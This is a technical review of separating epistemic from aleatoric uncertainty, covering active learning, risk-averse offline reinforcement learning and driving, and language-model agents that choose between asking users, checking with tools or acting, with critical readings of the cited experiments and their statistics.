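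BatchBALD, an extension of BALD, scores a whole batch by its mutual information, which should keep it from choosing near-duplicates. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) finds that BatchBALD still selects similar points and attributes this to a mixing of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A plausible reason is that when labels are noisy, a second label for nearly the same input still adds information. The paper's alternative uses only the variation in predicted probabilities between hypotheses, ignoring label noise, and was both faster and more effective.

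Even a perfect epistemic estimate would not be enough to decide which inputs to label. Paplhám and colleagues found that the true regret is a poor guide to this choice, presumably because a label can be most useful for what the model learns from it about other inputs.

### When total uncertainty gives the same ranking

Mittal and colleagues use an example with normally distributed outcomes. If the epistemic variance is $\sigma^2$ and the noise variance is $\tau^2$, the variance of the next outcome is $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$. When every input has the same noise variance, the noise adds the same constant to each total, so ranking inputs by total variance or by epistemic variance gives the same order. When the noise varies, the two rankings differ if an input with less epistemic variance than another has enough extra noise to give it the larger total variance.

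In this model, one label reduces the epistemic variance by an expected $\sigma^4/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$. The table compares three inputs, assuming each label is informative only about its own input.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic variance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noise variance | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Total variance | 2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Reduction from one label | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
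| BALD (bits) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

A and B have the same noise, and every row that measures uncertainty or the value of a label ranks A above B. C has by far the highest total variance, but its label is the least useful because noise hides most of the information it could provide. Epistemic variance alone doesn't show that C's label is less useful than A's, since the two inputs tie on it, so the policy also needs the aleatoric estimate. BALD accounts for the noise and ranks the three inputs correctly.

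This may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments. Where most labels are clear, as in standard image collections, total uncertainty and BALD often choose similar inputs, and small differences in the quality of the estimates can decide which does better. Depeweg and colleagues deliberately made the noise uneven. For payoffs of 0 or 1, an option that pays with probability $p$ has a noise variance of $p(1-p)$, so two options have the same noise only if they pay equally often or if their probabilities sum to 1, as with buttons that pay 60% and 40% of the time.

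When noise is uniform, only policies that rank options can do without separate estimates. A rule that stops buying labels once the total variance falls below 0.5 will never stop if the noise variance is 1. Thompson sampling also needs the epistemic variance on its own. Suppose two options have expected payoffs of 1 and 0, both have a noise variance of 1, and the agent has tried each so often that the epistemic variance is only 0.01. An agent that samples with the epistemic variance practically never picks the worse option, while one that samples with the total variance picks it 24% of the time, even with more data.

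## Avoiding risk in reinforcement learning and robot control

Uncertainty about an action is a reason to try it only if the agent can learn from the result and tolerate a bad one. Otherwise it's a reason to choose another action, and aleatoric uncertainty may then matter as much as epistemic.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each action and learns a policy that maximizes its total reward, the *return*. It normally learns by trial and error, but where errors are dangerous or expensive, *offline* reinforcement learning trains the policy on a fixed dataset of past actions and their results. The main difficulty, as Rigter (2022) describes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, is that a model learned from the dataset is inaccurate for actions the dataset doesn't cover, and training steers the policy towards whichever of these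 actions the model overrates. No new data arrive to correct the mistake, so an offline agent has to avoid epistemic uncertainty.

### One patient or a thousand

Even with a perfect model, the outcome of a single run can be uncertain. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few. Suppose it has a value of 10 for 90% of patients and −20 for the rest, while a mild treatment has a value of 5 for everyone. The aggressive treatment is better on average, at 7 against 5, but a risk-averse objective can still favour the mild one. A common risk-averse objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR is −20 for the aggressive treatment and 5 for the mild one.

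For a single patient, the cause of the 10% risk is irrelevant. It could be random variation between patients, or a 10% chance that the drug harms everybody. For a hospital with 1,000 patients, random variation means about 100 bad outcomes, while ignorance about the drug means a 10% chance of 1,000 bad outcomes. If $M$ is the unknown truth about the environment and $R$ is the return of one run, the average return over $n$ runs has the variance

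$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R_n) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid M]\big) + \tfrac1n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid M)\big]$$

As $n$ grows, the aleatoric part shrinks and the epistemic part stays the same. In the example, the standard deviation for one patient is 9 whether the risk is aleatoric or epistemic. For the average over 1,000 patients, it is 0.28 if the risk is aleatoric and still 9 if it is epistemic. Rigter therefore considers it natural to be neutral about aleatoric risk when a policy will run many times. The formula assumes that nobody changes the policy along the way, but a real hospital would presumably notice the harm and stop.

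### A weight for each kind of uncertainty

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* proposes a criterion with a separate weight for each kind. For a policy with total cost $C$ and a model with uncertain parameters $W$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \sqrt{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid W]\big) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid W)\big]}$$

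scaled here so that equal weights give the usual penalty on the standard deviation. A hospital that cares only about its average over 1,000 patients would set the aleatoric weight $\gamma$ to about 3% of the epistemic weight $\beta$.

Depeweg and colleagues link the epistemic term to model bias (the risk that the model's predictions of cost are wrong) and the aleatoric term to an aversion to noisy outcomes. A penalty that gives both terms the same weight ($\beta = \gamma$) can't treat these risks differently. A search over both weights includes equal weights, so it can't do worse than a single shared weight on the task used to choose them, but it adds another number to tune.

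Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a utility function instead of two weights. The agent applies it either to the return itself or to the expected return under each possible model:

$$\text{return: } \tfrac1\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \qquad\quad \text{expected return: } \tfrac1\beta \log \mathbb{E}_M\big[e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid M]}\big]$$

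Here a negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse. The table shows both objectives, with $\beta = -0.2$, for ten flips of the fair coin and ten flips of the trick coin, where each heads gives a reward of 1.

| | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 5 |
| Value, utility of the return | 4.75 | 2.83 |
| Value, utility of the expected return | 5 | 2.83 |

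An agent that applies the utility to the expected return ignores the fair coin's randomness, so it would choose the fair coin over a sure payment of 4.9, whereas an agent that applies the utility to the return itself would take the payment. The return version penalises both uncertainty about the model and randomness in outcomes, because it averages over both. It lowers the trick coin's value to 2.83, even though nothing about that coin is random once its type is fixed. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis are therefore not quite right to describe this version as sensitive only to the environment's randomness.

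Neither of their experiments compared the epistemic objective with the combined one, so they give little reason to prefer either. In a small gridworld, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, an agent with $\beta = -0.001$ was overly cautious, while agents with $-0.01$ and $-0.1$ behaved much like ordinary ones. More negative values should produce more caution, so these results probably reflect noisy training more than the objective.

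### One penalty for both

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argue that a policy should avoid a bad outcome whether it would come from a wrong model or from chance. Their offline method, 1R2R, averages the transition probabilities of all plausible models into one distribution $\bar T$ and applies a risk measure $\rho$, such as CVaR, at every step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \eta\, \rho\big(V(s')\big) \Big\}, \qquad s' \sim \bar T(\cdot \mid s,a)$$

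$V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, $r$ is the reward, and $\eta$ discounts later rewards. Since $\bar T$ contains both the disagreement between models and the noise within each one, $\rho$ penalises the two together. If both are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_A$, and the value changes linearly with the next state at a rate $K$, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the average value minus

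$$1.755\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

For $K = 1$, the penalty is 8.8 when $\sigma_E = 3$ and $\sigma_A = 4$, and it is the same when the two values are swapped.

1R2R trains an ensemble of models on the dataset and uses the ensemble to simulate short runs. For each simulated action, it draws several possible next states and continues from one of the worst. The policy then learns from both these pessimistic simulations and the real data.

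Rigter and colleagues first tested the method on D4RL, a standard offline benchmark with three simulated robots, scored by average return. It was competitive with the strongest risk-neutral methods. On data from random actions, removing either the risk aversion or the ensemble made training diverge for two of the three robots. The environments are deterministic, so there was no noise to avoid, and the result is good evidence that general risk aversion can keep a policy close to its data.

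The next two tasks involved randomness, and the aim was to get the best average result over the worst 10% of runs. In one, the agent exchanges currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. In the other, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effects vary. ORAAC and CODAC are earlier risk-averse methods. RAMBO, another method from the same researchers, guards against errors in the model but not against noise.

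| Method | Currency: worst 10% | Currency: average | HIV: worst 10% | HIV: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R without the ensemble | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

The two tasks seem to involve different kinds of risk. In the currency task, removing the ensemble hardly changed the results, so nearly all the benefit came from avoiding noise. In the HIV task, RAMBO did about as well as 1R2R without avoiding noise, so the risk probably came mostly from errors in the model. The same combined penalty worked on both tasks without anyone having to know in advance which kind of risk mattered.

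In the currency task, risk aversion through the combined penalty doubled the result in the worst runs but lowered the average by 21%. A firm that exchanges money every day and cares about its yearly total would want protection against model errors without a penalty on noise, but 1R2R cannot penalize model error alone.

Finally, Rigter and colleagues added random pushes to two of the robots. The table shows scores for the worst 10% of runs, averaged over both robots and two push strengths. CQL and TD3+BC are risk-neutral methods that discourage actions unlike those in the dataset.

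| Dataset | 1R2R | CODAC | RAMBO | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (a partly trained policy) | 31.2 | 32.4 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Medium-Replay (that policy's training history) | 42.9 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Medium-Expert (a mixture with expert runs) | 36.6 | 36.5 | 25.6 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

1R2R was clearly best on the varied data from the training history. On data that included expert runs, CQL and TD3+BC, which don't consider risk, did much better in the worst cases, presumably because staying close to an expert is already safe.

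These experiments don't directly compare one penalty with two. ORAAC and CODAC handle the two kinds of uncertainty with separate techniques, but they also learn without a model of the environment, so their weaker results could have causes other than that separation. The natural comparison would have been a version of 1R2R with separate weights for $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_A$. The researchers also tuned every method by running its policies in the real environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't do.

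### Acting on the wrong kind

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set out four requirements for an agent's uncertainty estimates:

- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains in an environment.
- An agent that samples actions by epistemic uncertainty should learn from fewer steps than one that samples them by aleatoric uncertainty.
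- Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training one.
- Sampling by epistemic uncertainty should also work better in new environments after training.

Charpentier and colleagues added dropout, ensembles, evidential networks and deep kernel learning to a standard agent. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft. Deep kernel learning measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data and gives only one uncertainty estimate. To sample by aleatoric uncertainty, the agent uses the noise it predicts to draw one possible return for each action, then takes the action with the highest draw. To sample by epistemic uncertainty, it draws one hypothesis about the expected returns, as in Thompson sampling.

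To test the agents in changed environments, they trained them all in the same way and then added increasingly strong noise to the observed states, the actions or the environment's response. Epistemic sampling earned significantly more reward than aleatoric sampling under every type of disturbance. Its rewards stayed high when only the environment's response changed, but fell under strong disturbances to states or actions.

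This confirms that predicted noise is a bad basis for choosing actions, as it was in the bandit problems. But the test had no agent that sampled by total uncertainty, so it can't show how much worse a combined estimate would have been.

Only the evidential network met all four requirements. The epistemic estimates from dropout and ensembles didn't fall during training and were poor at detecting states made of pure noise, yet both methods earned high rewards with epistemic sampling. An epistemic estimate can therefore help to choose actions even if it detects such states poorly. Deep kernel learning was among the best at detecting them, so a single score can work well for detection.

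### Different faults, different corrections

A penalty only makes an agent more cautious. Separate estimates should be more useful if each kind of uncertainty has its own remedy, as Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) propose in *TRIAGE*. They added two alarms to a trained policy for a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube. The alarm they call aleatoric goes off when sensor readings are far from those seen in normal operation. The one they call epistemic goes off when the arm and cube don't move as an ensemble of models predicts. They trained these models on noisy readings paired with the correct movements, so that sensor noise alone would rarely set off the epistemic alarm.

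The sensor alarm triggers a cleaner observation, and the movement alarm reduces the strength of the action by 30%. The baseline applies both corrections whenever either alarm goes off. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes in which the arm lifted the cube.

| Policy | No disturbance | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
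| Always clean the observation | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always weaken the action | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Both corrections on either alarm | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Matching correction for each alarm | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

The matching corrections performed best under every disturbance, and with the heavier cube the baseline did worse than no correction. The alarms distinguished the faults well. Noisy sensors set off the sensor alarm on 85.2% of steps and the movement alarm on 1.8%. The heavier cube set off the movement alarm on 12.4% of steps, mainly while the arm was gripping or holding it, and the sensor alarm on 6.1%, close to its normal rate of 4.8%. These rates are more relevant evidence of separation than the 0.048 correlation that Kumar and colleagues emphasise, which comes from a pedestrian-tracking dataset, not the robot.

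The baseline therefore had the same corrective actions available but could only apply them together. When both disturbances were present, it weakened the action on at least 85% of steps, while the separated policy did so on about 14%. Much of the baseline's disadvantage comes from this excessive weakening. When the action was reduced by 15% instead of 30%, the gap between the two policies shrank from 21.0 to 15.9 percentage points.

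A designer with a single score could also apply one correction instead of both. If the four conditions are equally common, always cleaning the observation succeeds in 77.2% of episodes, slightly more than the baseline's 76.7%. The separated policy succeeds in 89.6%, 12 points more than the best of these simpler policies.

The size of this advantage depends on the simulator. Kumar and colleagues clean an observation by averaging five new readings generated from the true state, which a real robot can't access. Cleaning makes accurate readings worse, which they attribute to artifacts of this resampling. A real noise filter might help less when the sensors are noisy and do less harm when they are accurate.

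The names of the alarms are also debatable. The "aleatoric" alarm uses a Mahalanobis distance, so an unusual but correctly measured position would set it off too. Whatever they are called, the alarms help the robot by distinguishing faults in its sensors from faults in its model of how things move.

In a second test, the same researchers used the two scores to choose among five sizes of object detector for tracking pedestrians. Using the separate scores took 58.2% less computation than always running the largest detector, while using a combined score took 44.6% less. With the combined score, the system wasted computation by switching to larger detectors for blurred images. Detection quality with the separate scores stayed within 0.4% of the largest detector's, but the comparison with the combined score covers only computation, so the extra computation may have improved accuracy somewhat.

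### Offline learning and driving since 2025

Recent offline methods often use a single penalty, and researchers disagree about what it measures. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that researchers have interpreted a penalty on ensemble variance as aleatoric, as epistemic and as both, and that such variance mixes the two. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two signals, disagreement between value estimates and the diversity of the dataset. It calls the diversity aleatoric uncertainty and gives the policy more freedom where it is high, which is the opposite of how 1R2R responds to noise. Diversity of past behaviour differs from randomness in outcomes, so the paper is not evidence about separate risk penalties.

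*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for conflating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It adds that the data collector's attitude to risk affects where epistemic uncertainty is high. Cautious drivers, for example, would leave few records of dangerous manoeuvres, so the riskiest actions would also be the least known. A penalty on either kind of uncertainty would then discourage most of the same actions.

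The strength of a penalty can matter as much as its type. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot with different weights on a penalty for epistemic uncertainty. A weight of 1 worked well. At 0.5 or less, the policy exploited errors in the model, and at 2 or more, it became too conservative. Comparing a well-tuned separate penalty with a badly tuned combined one would therefore show little about whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps.

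Driving researchers tend to estimate both kinds of uncertainty and then respond to them in the same way. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, combine them as $\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2}$, the same form as in 1R2R. A safety filter allows the car more freedom when this total is low and less when it is very high. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, one version of the system completed 92.3% of trips, and 4.5% ended in a collision or another violation. The best competing method completed 88.5%, and 11.5% ended in violations, but it drove faster on average (8.7 metres per second against 7.3). The competing methods differed from this system in many other ways, so the result supports the system as a whole rather than the combined score in particular.

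*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses separate thresholds for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but crossing either one during training has the same effect, which is that the car follows an expert's actions for a few steps. In fairly dense simulated traffic, the best version succeeded on 73.5% of trips, against 67.0% for an agent trained without advice. Advice can help with aleatoric uncertainty here because the expert has access to the state of every vehicle, including a car hidden behind a building, whose position the learner has no way to determine.

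After training, the expert is no longer available, and Abouelazm and colleagues had the car brake to a stop when aleatoric uncertainty alone was high. This raised the success rate to 76%, a small gain given that results varied by about 5 points between runs. A car trained with another measure of epistemic uncertainty succeeded on 71% of trips with the braking rule, less than the 72.6% reached by the best version without the rule. They didn't report a rule that brakes on epistemic or total uncertainty.

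*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is "not crucial", because both can feed into one estimate of risk. That seems right for a decision about braking, which helps with both a hidden car and an unfamiliar road layout. A single penalty for uncertainty is enough when caution is the only available response and only the worst outcome of each run matters. Separate weights become useful when the policy will run so often that noise averages out, and separate alarms become useful when each source of uncertainty has its own remedy. The framework acknowledges that the distinction helps engineers address uncertainty when data are limited. More training data could teach the driving system about the unfamiliar layout, but the system would need another sensor to see the hidden car.

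## Language-model agents that ask, check or act

A language-model agent works through a task in steps. Before each step, it can ask the user a question, check a fact with a tool, or act on the information it already has. If a customer wants "a later flight", the agent can't look up what time the customer has in mind. It can look up whether the fare rules allow the change, which the customer may not know. Two uncertainty estimates should be useful here for the same reason that two alarms were useful for the robot arm. However, the usual definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fit this situation badly.

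### Ambiguity before and after a question

In *Position*, Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conversation. The uncertainty that remains after the messages so far can be called aleatoric, because no model could do better with the same text. It can also be called epistemic if the agent can ask a follow-up question, because the next message may remove it. If the user can't answer that question, the uncertainty is irreducible again.

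Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's pragmatic definition, the uncertainty is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking. The label therefore depends on the decision, so a policy can't use the label to decide whether to ask.

Users often ask ambiguous questions. The first Harry Potter film came out on different dates in different countries, so a question about its release date has several right answers. More training data wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because only the user knows which country the question is about. *Position* cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries have ambiguities of this kind.

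The entropy decomposition still works if the hypotheses are about what the user means instead of about the world. Suppose the film has two release dates, the agent knows both, and the user is equally likely to mean either country, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the hypotheses are possible models of the world, the agent has only one, so the whole bit is aleatoric and the agent has no reason to ask. If the hypotheses are the countries the user might mean, the whole bit is mutual information, which the agent can remove by asking which country the user means.

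### One model and no ensemble

The first version has another weakness in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 papers with new experiments, points out that a deployed language model is a single set of weights. With only one model there is no disagreement to measure, so the mutual information is zero and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric. If a model has no information on whether a hotel accepts dogs and gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, the formula assigns it 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty.

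Researchers have tried several substitutes. One is an ensemble of LoRA adapters on a shared model, but its members disagree much less than independently trained models do. Another is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that probes can distinguish questions nobody could answer from those a larger model could.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, derive an epistemic estimate for a single model that answers questions about a supplied text. They define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the true distribution of the next token and the model's own, which is the regret under logarithmic loss. Since nobody knows the true distribution, they replace it with the output of the same model under an ideal prompt. The divergence is then at most

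$$2\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^* - h\rVert$$

where $h$ and $h^*$ are the final internal states of the actual and the ideally prompted model, and $W$ is the matrix that turns these states into token scores. The ideal prompt is unknown too, so they assume that three features make up most of the gap: relying on the text, understanding it and being honest about it. They use a small set of labelled examples to find a direction in the activations for each feature, then combine the three into one score.

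The score needs no repeated sampling, and it beat strong existing methods by up to 13 points on a measure of how well a score ranks wrong answers. This is good evidence that it is a better single score, but weaker evidence that it measures the divergence, which nobody observed. The ideal prompt is also the same for every input, so it can't supply the facts missing from each case. The estimate therefore mostly concerns how well a model uses information it already has, but an agent that needs to know whether a parcel has shipped doesn't have that information.

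### Asking the user or checking with tools

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, replace the ensemble of models with an ensemble of interpretations. They tested their method, PROUR, on τ-bench, where an agent helps simulated customers of a shop and an airline by using database tools and following company rules. At each decision, PROUR works as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation and proposes one interpretation of what the customer wants. It does this five times, each time without seeing its other proposals.
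2. For each interpretation, it proposes four possible next actions, such as a tool call with all its arguments. The valid proposals go into a shared list.
3. For each interpretation, the model computes how likely it would be to write each action on the list. Scaling these likelihoods to sum to one gives five distributions over the same actions.
4. The entropy decomposition splits the total uncertainty about the next action into the disagreement between interpretations and the average entropy within them.
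5. If the disagreement exceeds 0.25, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, if the entropy within interpretations exceeds 0.20, it checks with a tool. If neither number is above its threshold, it acts.

The agent considers asking first because what it needs to check may depend on what the customer wants. The table shows three idealised cases in which the possibilities are equally likely.

| Situation | Total (bits) | Between interpretations | Within interpretations | Response |
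|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Later" could mean tonight or tomorrow | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ask |
| "Later" means tonight, but the fare may forbid changes | 1 | 0 | 1 | Check |
| "Later" means tonight, and the fare allows changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Act |

The first two rows have the same numbers as the trick coin and the fair coin, but Li and colleagues reverse the usual labels. They call the disagreement aleatoric, because the ambiguity lies in the request, and the remaining entropy epistemic, because it reflects missing knowledge about the world. They acknowledge the reversal and use the names only to label where the missing information is. The reversal doesn't affect the policy, but "epistemic uncertainty" in this paper refers to a different term of the formula than it does in work that uses the standard labels, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

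Measuring disagreement over actions keeps the agent from asking a question before the answer would affect its next step. If the agent would look up the booking first under every interpretation of an ambiguous request, the disagreement is zero and it doesn't ask yet. The other term is harder to interpret because the entropy can be high when no information is missing, for example when two lookups are equally useful and can come in either order.

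The rule determines only whether the question goes to the user or to a separate verifier with read-only tools. A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters then writes the question. Li and colleagues trained this model on 500 shop conversations. They rewarded it according to how much the user's answer raised the log-likelihood of the customer's true goal, or how much the verifier's check raised the log-likelihood of the correct next action.

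### What PROUR's results show

The main test had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with three runs each. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small model, so all success rates are low.

| Policy | Shop | Airline | Average success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Asking only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| Checking only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.70 |
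| Prompted router | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.33 |

The prompted router is the same model, instructed to choose between asking, checking and acting but given no uncertainty estimates. PROUR beat it by 2.4 points on average. Even if all 495 runs of each policy were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so this gap alone is weak evidence that PROUR is better. On airline tasks, the check-only policy beat PROUR by the equivalent of one run in 150.

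Results were similar on a second benchmark, τ³-bench, without retraining. PROUR's average success rate was 29.0%, compared with 26.3% for the prompted router, although the prompted router did better on airline tasks (36% to 30%).

The quality of the questions mattered more than the choice of router. When an untrained version of the same small model wrote the questions, PROUR's success on τ-bench fell by 5.7 points to 22.5%. That drop is more than twice the gain from replacing the prompted router with the decomposition. With GLM-4-32B as the agent, tuning the thresholds for that model also raised success from 33.3% to 37.0%.

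More direct evidence for the split comes from 240 airline decisions that Li and colleagues labelled with the right response. Averaged over the three responses, PROUR's F1 score was 74% and the prompted router's was 54%. F1 falls when a method misses a response that was needed or uses one that wasn't. PROUR had some advantage, because Li and colleagues had tuned its thresholds on 240 shop decisions labelled in the same way.

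The method also takes a lot of computation. Each decision requires 30 model calls to estimate the two numbers, and the step counts in the table exclude these calls. Limiting the agent to 16 estimates per task gave 29.4% success in about 20% less time than setting no limit, so an agent doesn't need the split at every step.

### Where the missing information is

Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench conversations in which the agent faced some uncertainty. In 89.1% of them, the agent could get the missing information from tools, company rules, a calculation or the earlier conversation. In the other 10.9%, it needed to know the user's intentions or preferences. They conclude that an agent that always asks the user when uncertain would usually turn to the wrong source.

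The user-side share depends on how one classifies missing identifiers, such as a customer or reservation number. These make up the largest world-side category, with 6,438 steps. An agent can look some of them up but may have to ask the customer for others. Moving the whole category to the user side would raise that side's share from 11% to 45%, so the true share of steps that need the user is probably between those two figures.

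Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a router that receives one total-uncertainty score. The prompted router has no score, and of the other two variants, one can only ask and the other can only check. The results therefore don't establish that separate uncertainty estimates work better than a single score.

A single score doesn't show where the missing information is, but an agent can try one source and see whether the score falls. Suppose each check adds a loss of $k$, each question to the user adds a loss of $a$, and only the right source removes the uncertainty. If checking is the right action in 89.1% of cases, an agent with a perfect split would have an expected loss of $0.891k + 0.109a$ per uncertain step. A single-score agent that always checks first, and asks if the score stays high, would have an expected loss of $k + 0.109a$. The split reduces the loss by only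 $0.109k$, because checking first is usually right. At the higher estimate of the user's share, 45%, the reduction would be $0.45k$.

The saving is larger if a useless check is slow or expensive, or if the agent can't choose a sensible check before it knows the goal. It is smaller if the estimates lead the agent to the wrong source, as PROUR's sometimes do. A router that uses one total score and this default would be an easy and informative baseline to test.

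### Two scores from a prompt

Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities, and sampling dozens of outputs at each step is slow. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the model state two numbers with each action. *Request uncertainty* is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. *Action confidence* is the model's stated confidence that its next action will help. If request uncertainty is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. This is only loosely a decomposition, because the two numbers don't add up to a total.

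Matsnev tested each method with GPT-5.1 and four other models on altered versions of WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Matsnev made half the tasks in each benchmark vague, for example by removing a product's colour or asking the agent to put a mug "somewhere". An agent that asked about a vague task received the full instructions. Each method ran on about 100 tasks per model and benchmark.

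In both baselines, the agent writes down a single confidence score, and in one of them it also keeps its past scores in memory. The table gives averages over the five models, along with the scores an agent would get by asking on every task.

| | One score | One score, with memory | Two scores | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop: F1 for asking | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| WebShop: right decisions about asking | 32% | 29% | 49% | 50% |
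| WebShop: tasks completed | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% | not tested |
| ALFWorld: F1 for asking | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ALFWorld: right decisions about asking | 58% | 63% | 68% | 50% |
| ALFWorld: tasks completed | 41.2% | 41.1% | 37.3% | not tested |

Agents with two scores had a higher F1 than the baselines in deciding when to ask, for all five models on WebShop and for four of the five on ALFWorld. But on WebShop their decisions were no more accurate than chance, and asking every time would have given a higher F1. With one score, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about 5 of the 50 vague requests and 31 of the 50 complete ones. With two scores, it asked about 35 vague requests but still asked about 29 complete ones.

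The baselines' confidence score never triggered a question. Their prompt only had an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous, whereas the two-score prompt had a long explanation of how to recognise a vague request and required the model to ask above the threshold. The improvement could therefore come from better instructions and a firm rule. A fair test would give the baseline the same explanation without the second score, or have it ask whenever its confidence is low.

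Some evidence suggests that action confidence and request uncertainty measure different things. For GPT-5.1 on the original WebShop tasks, the last action-confidence score separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.90, while the first request-uncertainty score did no better than chance (0.44).

Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks overall. The drop on ALFWorld comes entirely from DeepSeek, which went from 54% to 23%, while the other four models improved slightly on average. Over all the benchmarks, including the unaltered ones, average success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.8% with memory and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev attributes this to "capability dilution", meaning that a model that must assess its uncertainty has less reasoning left for the task. That is plausible, but differences of about a point are too small to distinguish from chance with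 this number of runs.

The best threshold again varied widely between models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on ALFWorld increased DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

### What one score achieves over a long run

Lin and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence can add little in a long task. At each step, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding and its confidence in the current action. They compared these estimates with a simple statistical model that used only the step number. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a run would succeed. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

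| Model and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA (about 3 steps) | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld (up to 50 steps) | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld (up to 50 steps) | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs best because successful runs end early and failing ones continue until the limit. Llama's stated chance of success tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, although it was far too high. An agent's designer should therefore compare any uncertainty score with the step number before relying on it.

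Calibration also changed during the run, which the average concealed. Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success on ALFWorld was 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. In all four combinations of model and task that Lin and colleagues tested, the model was overconfident late in the run, when a warning would be most needed.

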